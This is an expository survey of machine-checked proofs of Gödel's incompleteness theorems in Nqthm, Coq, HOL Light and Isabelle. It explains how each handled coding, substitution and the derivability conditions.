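- Otherwise, (APP X Y) is the first element of X, followed by the result of applying APP to the rest of X and Y.

The prover accepts a recursive definition only if some measure of the arguments, here the length of X, shrinks with every recursive call. Every function in the logic therefore finishes on every input, and a new definition cannot introduce a contradiction.

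The logic has no quantifiers. The theorem (APP (APP X Y) Z) = (APP X (APP Y Z)) holds for all X, Y and Z, but a user cannot write "there is an X such that". To state that something exists, the user has to define a function that produces it.

This restriction makes it easier to automate induction. Since APP recurses on its first argument, the prover tries an induction on the length of X. If X is empty, both sides of the equation are (APP Y Z). Otherwise, both sides start with the first element of X, and the remaining elements are equal by the induction hypothesis. The prover finds this proof automatically by unfolding the definition of APP and rewriting terms.

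On its own, the prover doesn't get much further. The earliest version took no guidance, and Boyer and Moore say it could prove nothing much more difficult than the associativity of multiplication. They then let users propose lemmas, which the prover can use as rewrite rules once it has proved them. With the right lemmas, it proved Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity, a famous theorem of number theory. The user cannot intervene during a proof attempt, but can give hints beforehand, such as which induction to try. Boyer and Moore therefore consider the program more a proof checker than a theorem prover. Almost all of its successful users had taken their course.

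Unlike Lean, Nqthm has no small kernel. Its source files total about a million characters, and a mistake in the code that searches for proofs could make it accept a false statement as a theorem. Shankar (1985), in *Towards Mechanical Metamathematics*, lists this as a drawback and replies that many people have used and tested the program. Such testing gives weaker assurance than a small kernel does, although in 1990 Boyer and Moore knew of no bug affecting soundness in the version they released in 1988.

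### Formulas and proofs as lists

The object theory is Z2, a theory of finite sets that resembles HF and that Shankar took from Paul Cohen. Its rules of logic come from a textbook by Joseph Shoenfield, as Shankar explains in *The Statement of the Incompleteness Theorem* (1994). Shankar proved Rosser's version of the theorem, which assumes only that Z2 is consistent. He needs a chapter just to state the theorem, and most of that chapter defines what a proof in Z2 is.

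In the toy coding, ¬0=0 had the Gödel number 4200, and recovering 0=0 from it would require factoring 4200 into primes. In Shankar's 1985 version, ¬A is a list whose first element is the symbol NOT and whose second is A, so Lisp recovers A by returning the second element. The other formulas are similar lists that start with OR, FORSOME (for "there is"), or a relation symbol.

Substitution is a recursive function on such lists, and Shankar calls it the easiest operation to get wrong. To substitute a term for x, the function goes through the formula and replaces each free x. It leaves any subformula of the form ∃x A unchanged, because the quantifier binds x in A, but for ∃y A it continues into A. A separate function checks that no quantifier captures a variable of the new term.

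A proof is also a list of four parts: the kind of step that comes last, some hints, the conclusion, and the proofs of the premises. Shoenfield's cut rule, for example, derives B∨C from A∨B and ¬A∨C. When the last step is a cut, the checker reads A, B and C from the hints, confirms that the two smaller proofs end in A∨B and ¬A∨C, and then checks those proofs in the same way. Shankar's function PROVES takes a list and a formula and returns "true" if the list is a correct proof of the formula.

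PROVES also tests whether its second argument is a formula. Shankar calls this "cheating", because one could instead prove that the conclusion of a correct proof is always a formula. Having the program check took less work.

These functions replace the long chain of definitions that a paper proof needs to get from codes of terms to codes of proofs. They don't use the beta function or the Chinese remainder theorem, since Lisp already has lists. They also need no bounds on the size of codes, because the prover requires only a measure that shrinks at each recursive call, and a function that moves from a list to its parts has an obvious one.

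### Proving that proofs exist

The incompleteness proof requires many facts of the form "Z2 proves this formula". Shoenfield's logic is easy to define but very laborious to use, because each inference is such a small step. Even getting from A∨B to B∨A takes a short derivation, which applies the cut rule, with A in the role of C, to A∨B and the axiom ¬A∨A.

To avoid repeating this derivation each time, Shankar defined a function COMMUT-PROOF, which takes A, B and a proof of A∨B, and adds these steps. The prover showed that if the given proof is correct, the result is a correct proof of B∨A. Constructing the proof with a function is how a logic without "there is" can express that a proof exists. Shankar then had the prover use only the lemma about COMMUT-PROOF, not its definition, so that later proofs could treat the new rule as a single step. Shankar writes in *Derived Inference Rules* (1994)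 that without such rules, an interesting proof in Z2 would take "an unrealistic amount of labor".

The most powerful of these rules is the tautology theorem. A tautology is a formula that comes out true however one assigns "true" and "false" to its parts, such as ¬A∨A, and the theorem states that Z2 proves all of them. Shankar first wrote a program that recognizes tautologies. It keeps a list of formulas joined by "or" and breaks them up:

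- B∨C becomes two entries, B and C.
- ¬¬B becomes B.
- ¬(B∨C) splits the task into two, one with ¬B in its place and one with ¬C, and both must succeed.

When nothing is left to break up, the program answers "yes" if some formula appears together with its negation.

A second function follows the same steps and builds a formal proof. It starts from an axiom ¬A∨A, adds the other formulas in the list, and reverses each split. Adding the formulas requires a lemma that allows a disjunction to be enlarged or rearranged. Shankar describes the proof of this simple-looking lemma as extremely difficult.

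Since the prover has verified that the second function always works, nobody has to run it. On one example, the first function recognized a tautology in 0.1 seconds, while constructing and checking the formal proof took 12 minutes. Shankar advises taking this 7000-fold difference "with a lot of salt", because the checker was inefficient. On simpler examples the ratio was between 100 and 600.

Shankar could not use the theorem directly, because he mostly needed facts about formulas like ¬A∨A for an arbitrary A, and the program can only run on a particular formula. He instead used part of the program's correctness proof, which shows that the program accepts every formula that is true under all assignments. To show that ¬A∨A is provable in Z2, it was then enough to show that it is always true. This is a fact about the metatheory, and the prover could establish it automatically because "either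 A is false or A is true" is trivial in its own logic.

### One interpreter for every function

The diagonal lemma requires a formula that represents substitution, and the undecidable sentence requires one for the proof checker. Paper proofs usually show separately that each such function is representable. Shankar instead represented a Lisp interpreter, a function that takes a program and an input and returns the program's output.

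Suppose the formula E(p,x,y) represents this function in Z2, so that it expresses "program p returns y on input x". Fixing p as the program for substitution gives a formula that represents substitution, and fixing p as the program for checking proofs gives one that represents proof checking. To represent any other function, we need only write a program and prove that it computes the function.

Boyer and Moore had already used Lisp in this way in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (1982), where the prover checked that no program can decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Their proof is about Lisp programs, while the usual one is about Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that work on a tape of symbols. Using Lisp helps more in the incompleteness proof, because formulas and proofs are already Lisp data, whereas for a Turing machine someone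 would have to write them on a tape.

The remaining step is to prove that Z2 represents the interpreter. Whenever a program returns an output, Z2 must prove that it returns that output and no other. An interpreter looks up the values of variables, takes lists apart and joins them, chooses between the branches of an "if", and calls other functions, and each of these operations needs its own proofs in Z2. The derived rules help here, as does the fact that Z2, like HF, is about sets. Even so, Paulson calls this step "a tremendous technical feat".

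### A sentence about a search

In *The Undecidable Sentence*, Shankar (1994) builds Rosser's trick into a program called Theorem. Given a formula X, Theorem goes through all proofs in Z2 one by one until it finds a proof of X or of ¬X. It returns T ("true") if it finds a proof of X and F ("false") if it finds a proof of ¬X.

Shankar uses Gödel numbers only to go through the proofs in order, assigning a different number to each. He first turns a proof into a simpler expression, then turns that expression into a number. In the second stage, a number X becomes the odd number 2X+1, which leaves the even numbers for everything else.

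If Z2 proves neither X nor ¬X, the search never ends, so the prover would not accept Theorem as a definition in its own logic. But a program is just a list, and the interpreter can run it. The interpreter itself must be a function that always finishes, which is possible if each run has a limit on its length.

The undecidable sentence U expresses that Theorem returns F when applied to U. If Z2 proves either U or ¬U, the search ends, and there are two cases.

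1. If it returns T, it has found a proof of U. Z2 also proves that the search returns T and nothing else, so it proves that the search does not return F. That is ¬U.
2. If it returns F, it has found a proof of ¬U. Z2 also proves that the search returns F, and that is U.

In both cases Z2 proves U and ¬U, so if Z2 is consistent, it proves neither. Rosser's pen-and-paper argument compares proofs inside the object theory, but here the program compares them, and Z2 only has to represent the computation. The result also suits a logic without existential quantifiers, because the argument gives a method for turning a proof of either sentence into a proof of the other.

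### What the proof took

Shankar spent about four weeks writing out a plan for the tautology theorem alone, and another three or four getting the prover to accept it. The result was about 200 definitions and lemmas, or 35 typed pages. In a mailing-list message, *shankar book, questions on g"odel's result + recursion*, vznuri (2001) recalls that the whole project took 18 months and many tens of thousands of lines. The line count is only a rough guide, because vznuri looked for the exact number in the book and could not find it again. The University of Texas at Austin's *Some Examples of Nqthm-1992 Use* links to both Shankar's input and the prover's output.

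Shankar compares mechanizing Shoenfield's proof of the tautology theorem to turning a careful specification into a program. A textbook can write "a formula of the form A∨B" or put three dots in a list, but Nqthm had nothing equivalent. The mechanical proof exposed a few small gaps in Shoenfield's exposition but no mistakes. This fits Shankar's view in *Conclusions* (1994) that proofs are not a means to certainty, and that formalizing an argument is useful because it reveals weak points and hidden assumptions.

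Shankar mechanized only the first theorem, and this design would not have saved the same work on the second. Because Z2 represents the interpreter, it can prove what a particular program does on a particular input, but D2 and D3 are about arbitrary proofs. The Boyer–Moore prover can reason about arbitrary proofs in the metatheory, but that would not supply the derivations needed in Z2. The usual method for D3 would require proving inside Z2 that Z2 represents the interpreter.

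## The first theorem in Coq and HOL Light, 2005 to 2009

Shankar's object theory is about finite sets. Russell O'Connor and John Harrison later mechanized the first theorem for theories of arithmetic, whose only objects are numbers. O'Connor's proof is about ten times as long as Harrison's, mainly because the two proofs treat coded syntax differently.

O'Connor (2005), in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, proved the first incompleteness theorem in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Coq's logic is constructive, so a proof that something exists must show how to construct it. His doctoral thesis, *Incompleteness & Completeness* (O'Connor, 2009), gives a fuller account. He chose the theorem as an extreme example of a proof that people present without its details. He had used Coq for only a few months, and his most significant earlier proof was that there are infinitely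 many primes. The work took sixteen months, compared with Shankar's eighteen.

### Essential incompleteness

The object theory, NN, has the symbols 0, S, +, × and <, and no induction. Six of its nine axioms are the usual basic laws for S, + and ×. The other three are about order:

- No number is less than 0.
- If x < S(y), then x = y or x < y.
- For all x and y, either x < y or x = y or y < x.

NN is neither weaker nor stronger than Robinson arithmetic Q, but O'Connor notes that the proof relies on only a few lemmas that both theories prove. Richard Hodel's textbook, which O'Connor followed, has a tenth axiom, the converse of the second law of order. Leo Harrington, O'Connor's adviser at Berkeley, pointed out that the proof uses this axiom only when y is a numeral, and NN proves each of those instances.

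If NN were merely incomplete, a few more axioms might complete it. O'Connor proved that NN is essentially incomplete, which rules this out for every reasonable choice of axioms. The Coq theorem is about any theory T in the language of NN that meets three conditions:

- T includes the axioms of NN.
- T represents its own axioms. That is, there is a formula that T proves for the code of each axiom and refutes for the code of every other formula.
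- Every formula either is or is not an axiom of T. In classical logic this is trivial, but in Coq a proof of it has to provide a way to decide which. Rosser's argument needs this because it searches through finitely many candidate proofs.

The conclusion is that there is a sentence φ such that if T proves either φ or ¬φ, then T is inconsistent.

The condition that T represents its axioms is weaker than the usual condition that a program can recognize them, because NN already represents every set a program can recognize. The theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic is complete, so by the theorem it cannot represent its own axioms. Therefore no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of true sentences. This is Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, which O'Connor mentions as a possible application. Shankar's version covers only finite extensions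 of his set theory, while O'Connor's also allows infinitely many new axioms.

### Substitution with named variables

O'Connor defined first-order logic once, for any choice of function and relation symbols. His definition uses Coq's dependent types, which can depend on values such as the number of arguments a symbol takes, so one cannot write a term that gives + three arguments. But these types made some trivial facts awkward to prove. For example, it was surprisingly difficult to prove that a list of terms of length zero is the empty list.

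O'Connor gave variables numbered names, as in a textbook, partly so that readers would recognize the definition of a formula and trust it. His substitution function renames the bound variable to keep quantifiers from capturing variables. To substitute y for x in ∀y (x=y), it first replaces the bound y with a new variable z, which gives ∀z (x=z), and then replaces x with y, which gives ∀z (y=z). Shankar relied on a separate check to prevent capture, and Hodel's book forbids substitutions that would cause it.

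The function thus calls itself twice, and the second call is on x=z, which is not part of the original formula. Coq automatically accepts a recursive definition only if every recursive call is on part of the input, so O'Connor had to prove that each call is on a formula of smaller depth.

The larger cost came from three lemmas about substitution. Write φ[x/s] for the result of putting s for x in φ.

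| Lemma | Statement | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | φ[x/s] ↔ φ | x is not free in φ |
| Chaining | φ[x/y][y/s] ↔ φ[x/s] | y is not free in φ, unless y is x |
| Swapping | φ[x/s][y/t] ↔ φ[y/t][x/s] | x and y differ, x is not in t, and y is not in s |

The two sides may be different formulas because their bound variables may be renamed differently, so O'Connor had to show that they are provably equivalent in the object logic.

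Even the deletion lemma depends on the others. Suppose x is not free in ∀y ψ. Substituting s for x should change nothing, but it may rename y to z and produce ∀z ψ[y/z][x/s]. Renaming z back to y turns the body into ψ[y/z][x/s][z/y]. The swapping lemma moves [x/s] to the end, and the deletion lemma removes it. The chaining lemma then reduces ψ[y/z][z/y] to ψ[y/y], which is ψ.

The proofs of chaining and swapping also needed all three lemmas, so O'Connor proved the three together in a single induction of about 1,900 lines. Hodel's textbook does not discuss any of them. O'Connor concluded that the definition of substitution caused the difficulty. If substitution replaces all variables simultaneously, each recursive call is on a part of the formula, and replacing one variable is a special case.

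### Representing every primitive recursive function

To code formulas as numbers, O'Connor used Cantor's pairing function, which assigns a different number to each pair:

pair(a,b) = a + (1 + 2 + … + (a+b)).

For example, pair(2,5) = 2 + 28 = 30. Decoding 30 starts with the largest sum 1 + 2 + … + n that does not exceed it, which is 28, with n = 7. The first number is then 30 − 28 = 2 and the second is 7 − 2 = 5. If A has code a and B has code b, then ¬A has code pair(2,a) and A→B has code pair(1, pair(a,b)). Unlike Gödel's coding, this one requires no theorems about prime factors.

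Instead of representing an interpreter, as Shankar did, O'Connor took the more common textbook route through primitive recursive functions. These are the functions one can build from zero, the successor function and the functions that pick out one of their arguments, using composition and recursion of the form

f(0,a) = g(a),
f(n+1,a) = h(n, f(n,a), a).

For example, multiplication is the case where g(a) is 0 and h adds a to the previous value. This approach involves proving that NN represents every primitive recursive function and that the operations on codes are primitive recursive.

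The proof that NN represents all these functions follows the way they are built. The basic functions are easy. For the composition h(g(x)), the formula is "there is a u such that u = g(x) and y = h(u)". In general, h takes m arguments, each computed by a function of n arguments. Hodel's textbook proof uses ellipses for this case, but a proof assistant requires an explicit induction, which the textbook does not specify. O'Connor found that the induction works if the numbering of the intermediate variables can start at any sufficiently large index.

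For recursion, the formula states that there is a sequence, coded by the beta function, that starts with g(a), continues according to h and ends with the required value. NN must also prove that there is only one such value, and O'Connor could achieve this only by requiring the smallest code. Suppose w is in fact the smallest code that works. NN can prove by calculation that w works and that no smaller number does. By the third law of order, any other number is either below w, and so does not work, or above w, and so is not the smallest. NN can therefore prove without induction that the value is unique.

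O'Connor counts this among the most difficult parts of the project. The formula contains many quantifiers, and he constantly had to show that a variable was not free in a subformula. He wrote a program to generate these proofs, which took several hours to run in an early version of Coq. The Coq developers later stopped the system from unfolding the definition of substitution while it ran, and by 2009 the whole file took under 90 seconds to check.

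### Substitution on codes

The operations on codes are a separate set of functions. One of them, codeSubFormula, takes the code of a formula φ, the index of a variable x and the code of a term s. O'Connor had to prove two things about it:

- It returns the code of φ[x/s].
- It is primitive recursive.

Many operations can be shown to be primitive recursive almost immediately from their definitions. Joining two lists is an example. The empty list has code 0, and a list with first element a and remaining elements coded by r has code 1 + pair(a,r). Since r is smaller than this code, the joining function can call itself on r. O'Connor also proved a general theorem that recursion on smaller numbers gives a primitive recursive function.

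Substitution does not fit this pattern. When it renames the bound variable of ∀y φ to z, the second call works on φ[y/z]. This formula has smaller depth than ∀y φ, which was enough for Coq. But its code may be larger, because z may have a much higher index than y. O'Connor adds that simultaneous substitution would not have solved this problem, since the list of replacements in its input can grow.

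His solution, inspired by Shankar's work, was to search for a record of the whole computation. The record, or trace, is a tree in which each node contains the input and output of one call, and its children are the calls it makes. When substituting s for x in ∀y φ requires renaming, the node has two children:

- The left child puts z for y in φ.
- The right child puts s for x in the output of the left child.

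The output of the node must be the output of the right child with ∀z in front. A function that checks a trace needs to call itself only on subtrees, whose codes are smaller than the code of the whole tree. Checking is therefore primitive recursive, even though the obvious way of substituting is not.

A search is primitive recursive if a primitive recursive function bounds it, so O'Connor needed such a bound on the code of the trace. If φ has depth d, no variable created along the way has an index above the largest index in the input plus 3^d. He used this limit to construct a full binary tree of depth d whose nodes contain numbers at least as large as any that could appear in the real trace. The code of this tree is the bound. He used the code of φ in place of d because it is larger and easier to work with.

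The function codeSubFormula tries every number up to the bound until it finds a correct trace, and then reads the result from it. This would be too slow to be practical, but the proof only needs such a function to exist. O'Connor still had to prove that the search always succeeds and that the result is correct. Hodel's book avoids all of this by only sketching the algorithms. Its version of substitution would also have made the proof much easier, since it never renames a variable. O'Connor's definition added work both in the lemmas about formulas and in the functions on codes.

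### From proof checking to Peano arithmetic

The function checkPrf takes the codes of a formula and a proof. It returns 0 if the proof does not prove the formula, and otherwise 1 plus the code of the list of axioms used. O'Connor proved that it is primitive recursive and that it accepts exactly the correct proofs. The function lists the axioms without checking whether they belong to a particular theory, so it works for every theory T. A number codes a proof in T if checkPrf accepts it and every axiom on the list satisfies the formula that represents T's axioms. The diagonal lemma and Rosser's trick then give the theorem.

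Peano arithmetic (PA) needed an extra step, because its language has no symbol for order. O'Connor translated x<y as ∃z (x+S(z)=y) and used the translation to carry theorems between the languages with and without the symbol. He also proved in Coq that PA is consistent, by showing that the natural numbers satisfy its axioms. (PA's logic is classical and Coq's is not, so he first inserted double negations into the formulas.) He could therefore prove, without assuming consistency, that there is a sentence PA neither proves nor refutes.

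A reader can check this last statement without looking at the coding, whereas the general theorem involves codes in the condition that T represents its axioms. Since the proof is constructive, Coq could in principle compute the undecidable sentence. O'Connor did not attempt this, partly because the sentence contains the code of most of itself, written as a numeral with one S for every unit.

### How far O'Connor got with the second theorem

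Like Shankar's proof, O'Connor's is in the metatheory and does not supply the derivations inside the object theory that the second theorem needs. The thesis reports a Coq proof of the second theorem that assumes the derivability conditions. The derivation from these conditions is short, and proving them is most of the work that the second theorem adds to the first. O'Connor found D1 easy to prove because it is nearly the same as a fact used in the first theorem. D2 and D3 remained unproved, and he expected D3 to be the most difficult. This agrees with Saitou and Noguchi, who write that his implementation takes several facts needed for the second theorem as axioms.

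O'Connor had made some preparations for D3. The usual proof covers all Σ1 formulas, so he wrote the formulas for primitive recursive functions in a form that is clearly Σ1. This took extra care where a formula requires the smallest code. Such a formula states that one number satisfies a condition and that smaller numbers do not, and the negation of a Σ1 formula is not in general Σ1. He therefore used two versions of the condition, one to state that a number satisfies it and one to state that a number does not. He did not prove in Coq that the resulting formulas are Σ1, since the first theorem does not require it.

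Other Coq users have kept the proof working. O'Connor's *Goedel*, the project page, lists Pierre Castéran as the maintainer. Rocq Prover's *coq-goedel* (2021) has a release for Coq versions from 8.11 up to, but not including, 8.17. The release depends on the Hydra Battles library, which now contains part of O'Connor's code.

### Harrison's proof through truth

Harrison proved the theorem in HOL Light, a proof assistant based on classical higher-order logic. Paulson dates the proof to 2004 and notes that Harrison never published a paper on it, though his *Handbook of Practical Logic and Automated Reasoning* (2009) devotes a few pages to Gödel's theorems. There he defines Σ1 formulas and their negations, called Π1 formulas, and relates truth to provability.

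A formula defines a relation if it is true of the right numbers. For example, x+x=y defines "y is twice x" whether or not any theory proves 2+2=4. Truth here concerns the metatheory's own natural numbers, so showing that a formula defines a relation, unlike showing that it represents one, requires no derivations in the object theory.

This already gives a weak form of the first theorem. Arithmetic can define provability in T but, by Tarski's theorem, not truth, so the provable sentences cannot be exactly the true ones. If T proves only true sentences, there must then be a true sentence that T does not prove.

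The stronger form uses Σ1-completeness, the property that T proves every true Σ1 sentence. Suppose that T is consistent and Σ1-complete, and that a Σ1 formula defines provability in T. The diagonal construction then gives a sentence G that is true if and only if T does not prove it, and the negation of G is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence.

If T proved G, then G would be false. ¬G would then be a true Σ1 sentence, so T would prove ¬G too and be inconsistent. Therefore T does not prove G, and G is true. As in Gödel's argument, Σ1-soundness then rules out a proof of ¬G.

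The argument requires only that G is true if and only if T does not prove G. T does not have to prove this equivalence.

According to O'Connor, Harrison proved that Σ1-complete theories are essentially incomplete, but had not shown that any particular theory is Σ1-complete. The 2009 thesis repeats this. Applying the theorem to PA would therefore still have required a proof that PA is Σ1-complete. This gap is much smaller than the one in O'Connor's second theorem, where the same proof has to be formalized inside T.

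In 2005 O'Connor counted 7,036 lines of specifications and 37,906 lines of proof, about 45,000 in total. O'Connor's thesis gives slightly higher figures, 7,223 and 38,469. Paulson gives 4,400 lines for Harrison's proof, citing an email from Harrison, and 20,000 for Shankar's. Paulson warns that such comparisons are "almost meaningless" because the proofs differ so much. O'Connor's, for instance, covers a very general syntax.

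Still, using truth removes some of O'Connor's most laborious steps. A Σ1 definition of substitution can state that a correct trace exists without bounding its size. There is no need to show that the function is primitive recursive, and the theory does not have to prove that the result is unique. O'Connor's inexperience also added to the length. He admits that the 1,900-line proof is not well written and says he did a lot of cutting and pasting.

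O'Connor later regretted nearly all of the main design choices, including named variables, replacing one variable at a time and primitive recursive functions, but not Cantor's pairing function. He would have considered partial recursive functions, which need not return a value for every input. Later Coq proofs do start from a general notion of computability. He also suspected that when mathematicians leave out tedious proofs, as they do with substitution, it is a sign that they are using the wrong structures.

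## The second theorem in Isabelle, 2013

Paulson's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2013), a set of files in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, contains the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem and a new proof of the first theorem. A logician had suggested to Paulson that nobody had ever proved the second theorem rigorously. By the end of the project, Paulson sympathized with this view because most published proofs have substantial gaps.

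Paulson worked from an unusually detailed text, Świerczkowski's *Finite sets and Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2003). Its object theory is HF, the theory of hereditarily finite sets. Paulson guesses that nobody had mechanized the second theorem earlier because nobody who might have tried knew of this text.

### Sets in place of numbers

HF has a constant 0 for the empty set, the relation ∈, and a single function symbol ◁, pronounced "eats". The set x◁y is x with y added as a member. There are two axioms and an induction scheme:

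- HF1: z = 0 ↔ ∀x (x ∉ z)
- HF2: z = x◁y ↔ ∀u (u ∈ z ↔ u ∈ x ∨ u = y)
- HF3: φ(0) ∧ ∀x∀y (φ(x) ∧ φ(y) → φ(x◁y)) → ∀x φ(x), for every formula φ

The number 1 is {0}, or 0◁0, and 2 is {0,1}, or 1◁1. In general n+1 is n◁n.

The beta function coded the sequence (1,2,4) as the numbers 67 and 2. In HF the sequence is the set {⟨0,1⟩, ⟨1,2⟩, ⟨2,4⟩}, where the pair ⟨x,y⟩ is {{x},{x,y}}. Extending a sequence s by an entry y at position k gives s◁⟨k,y⟩. The first theorem doesn't need addition inside HF. The second does, because appending one sequence to another changes the positions of the appended entries, but it doesn't need multiplication or prime numbers.

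The advantage of using sets is that nobody has to derive number theory inside the object theory, where there is no simplifier and no recursion. As a computer scientist, Paulson sees no obvious reason to find {{x},{x,y}} more natural than 2ˣ3ʸ.

Coding also becomes simpler. The constant 0 is its own code, and the other symbols get tuples of zeros: ⟨0,0⟩ for ∈, ⟨0,0,0⟩ for ◁, and so on. The formula t∈u has the code ⟨⟨0,0⟩, ⌜t⌝, ⌜u⌝⟩. Take 0∈0, the falsehood that Paulson uses as ⊥. Its code is ⟨⟨0,0⟩,0,0⟩. A triple is a pair whose second part is again a pair, so this is ⟨⟨0,0⟩,⟨0,0⟩⟩. Since ⟨x,x⟩ is just {{x}}, the whole code comes to {{{{0}}}}, and Con(HF) expresses that HF does not prove the formula with this code. (Strictly, the code is a term of HF that names this set. Textbooks tend to ignore the distinction, but a mechanized proof cannot, because the undecidable sentence has to contain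 a term.)

### Two treatments of bound variables

Because O'Connor used named variables, he needed a 1,900-line induction about substitution. Paulson avoided it by using Isabelle's nominal package, which treats formulas that differ only in the names of their bound variables as the same formula. For example, ∃x∃y (x>y) and ∃v∃w (v>w) are one formula, just as {0,1} and {1,0} are one set. When substituting a term t into ∃y φ, one can therefore assume that y does not occur in t, so the definition of substitution doesn't have to rename anything. Paulson proves one of O'Connor's three lemmas, that the order of two substitutions can be swapped, in two steps, by induction on the formula and then an automatic tactic.

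The package also creates extra work. Each function on formulas needs a proof that it doesn't depend on the names of bound variables, and Paulson had to ask the package's author, Christian Urban, for help with some of these proofs. Over 900 lines of the development state that some variable is "fresh", meaning it does not occur in certain other expressions. While Paulson was working on the development, single proofs often took minutes to run.

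Paulson used de Bruijn indices for the codes inside HF. He could not use nominal syntax there because he would have had to develop its theory within HF, and each formula would have been an infinite set of renamed variants, while HF contains only finite sets. De Bruijn indices replace each bound variable with a number that identifies its quantifier, counting outwards from 0 for the nearest. For example, ∃x∃y (x∈y) becomes ∃∃(1∈0). This notation is hard to read, but nobody needs to read the codes. Formulas that differ only in bound names get the same code, and substitution cannot capture a variable because there are no bound names to clash with.

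Paulson had used indices throughout an earlier project, on Gödel's proof that the axiom of choice is consistent with the rest of set theory, and found the loss of readability a severe obstacle. In the new proof he therefore reasons about formulas in nominal syntax and translates them into indices only to code them. Isabelle checks that the translation is exact, and Paulson found this part easy.

### Getting HF to prove things

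Świerczkowski's proof system has two rules of inference and a handful of axioms. Paulson thought it would be virtually impossible to prove anything in it, so he added hypotheses, writing H ⊢ A to mean that A is provable from the formulas in H, and derived convenient rules for each connective. This took nearly 1,600 lines. Even refuting 0∈0 caused trouble, because the refutation uses the axiom HF1, which contains "for all". The system defines "for all" through negation and "there is", and deriving its usual laws seemed to require already having a falsehood. Paulson developed subsets, ordered pairs, numbers and sequences in about 1,300 more lines, mostly derivations inside HF.

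To keep such derivations to a minimum, Paulson proved that HF proves every true Σ sentence. Σ formulas are the counterpart of the Σ1 formulas of arithmetic. They start from t∈u and t=u and use "and", "or", "there is" and "for every x in t". The proof resembles the one for arithmetic except at the bottom. There, a true equation between numerals is a matter of calculation. For sets, t∈u depends on whether t equals some member of u, and equality depends in turn on membership. Paulson broke the circle by treating ∈ and ⊆ together, in an induction on the combined size of t and u that uses these facts:

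- z∈0 is false, and z∈x◁y ↔ (z∈x ∨ z=y).
- 0⊆z is true, and x◁y⊆z ↔ (x⊆z ∧ y∈z).
- x=y ↔ (x⊆y ∧ y⊆x).

The development uses the theorem about true Σ sentences eight times, and Paulson says that without it he would have needed gigantic explicit derivations. The proof of D3 also uses the same facts about ∈ and ⊆.

### From "is a term" to "is provable"

The simplest definition leading up to Pr is that of a constant term, which has no variables. A set t codes a constant term if it is the last entry of a sequence in which every entry is either 0 or ⟨⌜◁⌝,u,v⟩, where u and v are earlier entries. The definition of a term also allows variables. The definition of substitution uses a sequence of pairs, each containing an expression before and after the substitution.

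Formulas can be defined only after an operation called abstraction, which replaces a free variable with an index so that a quantifier can bind it. Abstraction needs triples, because it must also track how many quantifiers it has passed, and the HF formula that defines it has 12 bound variables. The definitions of axioms, rules of inference, proofs and finally Pr follow. "x does not occur in φ" needs no separate definition, because it can be expressed as "substituting 0 for x in φ gives φ".

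Świerczkowski presents 34 technical definitions of this kind and justifies them in seven lines. Paulson (2022), in *Formalising Gödel's incompleteness theorems, II*, calls checking that they work "a particularly tiresome step that most authors omit". He needed nearly 180 lines for HF's induction scheme alone, 120 of them to prove that he had coded it correctly.

Paulson made the definitions easier to check by writing each one twice, once as a formula of HF and once as a "shadow" in Isabelle's own logic. He could then use Isabelle's full automation on the shadow versions to show that "is a term" holds of exactly the codes of terms, and likewise for the other predicates. The HF versions are Σ formulas, so whenever a shadow predicate holds of a particular code, HF proves the corresponding sentence.

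D1 follows as in arithmetic. Paulson also proved the converse, that HF proves φ if it proves Pr(⌜φ⌝). Since HF proves only true sentences, Pr(⌜φ⌝) is then true, so a proof of φ exists.

The diagonal lemma needs a formula for the operation that substitutes the code of a formula into the formula itself. For any particular formula, HF proves what the result is, because this is a true Σ sentence. But HF must also prove that the result is unique for arbitrary codes, which is neither a sentence nor a Σ formula. Paulson (2017), in *Godel and PA*, calls such derivations the penalty for leaving quantifiers unbounded. Unlike O'Connor's object theory, HF has induction, so Paulson could prove uniqueness by induction on the length of the sequences, in about 600 lines of single inference steps. The diagonal lemma then took 25 lines.

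### Arbitrary codes

As in arithmetic, D2 requires the object theory to prove that sequences can be joined. For D3, HF must also prove that its coded operations behave properly on arbitrary codes, and the theorem about true Σ sentences does not help there. One such fact is that if a substitution turns t₁ into u₁ and t₂ into u₂, it turns t₁◁t₂ into u₁◁u₂. The proof of this obvious fact took nearly 150 lines. By definition, there are two sequences that record the smaller substitutions, and HF must combine them, add an entry for the new term, and show that every entry of the result is still justified. The corresponding proof for negation took about 100 lines.

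A shortcut Paulson had taken for the first theorem made this worse. For convenience, he had let these sequences continue past the entry that matters, so now he had to cut each one to the right length before extending it. The proofs of these facts about coded operations, and of the laws of addition and sequences they rely on, take up over 2,800 lines. He wrote many of them by copying and editing an earlier proof.

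### A set has no standard name

In arithmetic, D3 came from the statement φ(x) → Pr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝), where ẋ is the numeral of x. The obvious counterpart of the numeral in HF would be a function Q that takes a set to the code of a term for it:

Q(0) = 0
Q(x◁y) = ⟨⌜◁⌝, Q(x), Q(y)⟩

Unfortunately, there is no such function. The set {0,1} is both (0◁0)◁1 and (0◁1)◁0, and the second equation gives a different code for each. Even {0} is both 0◁0 and (0◁0)◁0. (The diagonal lemma also has to form codes of codes, but there the problem doesn't arise. The only sets involved are nested pairs of numbers, which do have a standard form.)

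Świerczkowski's remedy was to order all the sets and always add a set's members in that order. Such an order is easy to define outside HF. Paulson (2022), in *The hereditarily finite sets*, gives each set x a number f(x), the sum of 2 to the power f(y) over all members y of x. The sets 0, {0}, {1} and {0,1} get the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and every number is assigned to exactly one set. But using this order would require defining f and proving its properties within HF, which would bring back much of the arithmetic that using sets was meant to avoid. Świerczkowski sketched a different definition, but Paulson found the details complicated and incomplete. Paulson considers this the one significant gap in Świerczkowski's text.

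Paulson closed it by doing without the function. He defined a relation QR(x,s), meaning that s codes a term for x, with two clauses:

- QR(0,0).
- If QR(x,s) and QR(y,t), then QR(x◁y, ⟨⌜◁⌝,s,t⟩).

A set can now have many names, but D3 requires only that every set have at least one, which HF proves by induction. The general statement becomes that if QR(x,s) and φ(x) hold, then HF proves the sentence obtained from φ by replacing x with the term coded by s. D3 is the case where φ is a sentence of the form Pr(⌜ψ⌝), which has no free variable to replace.

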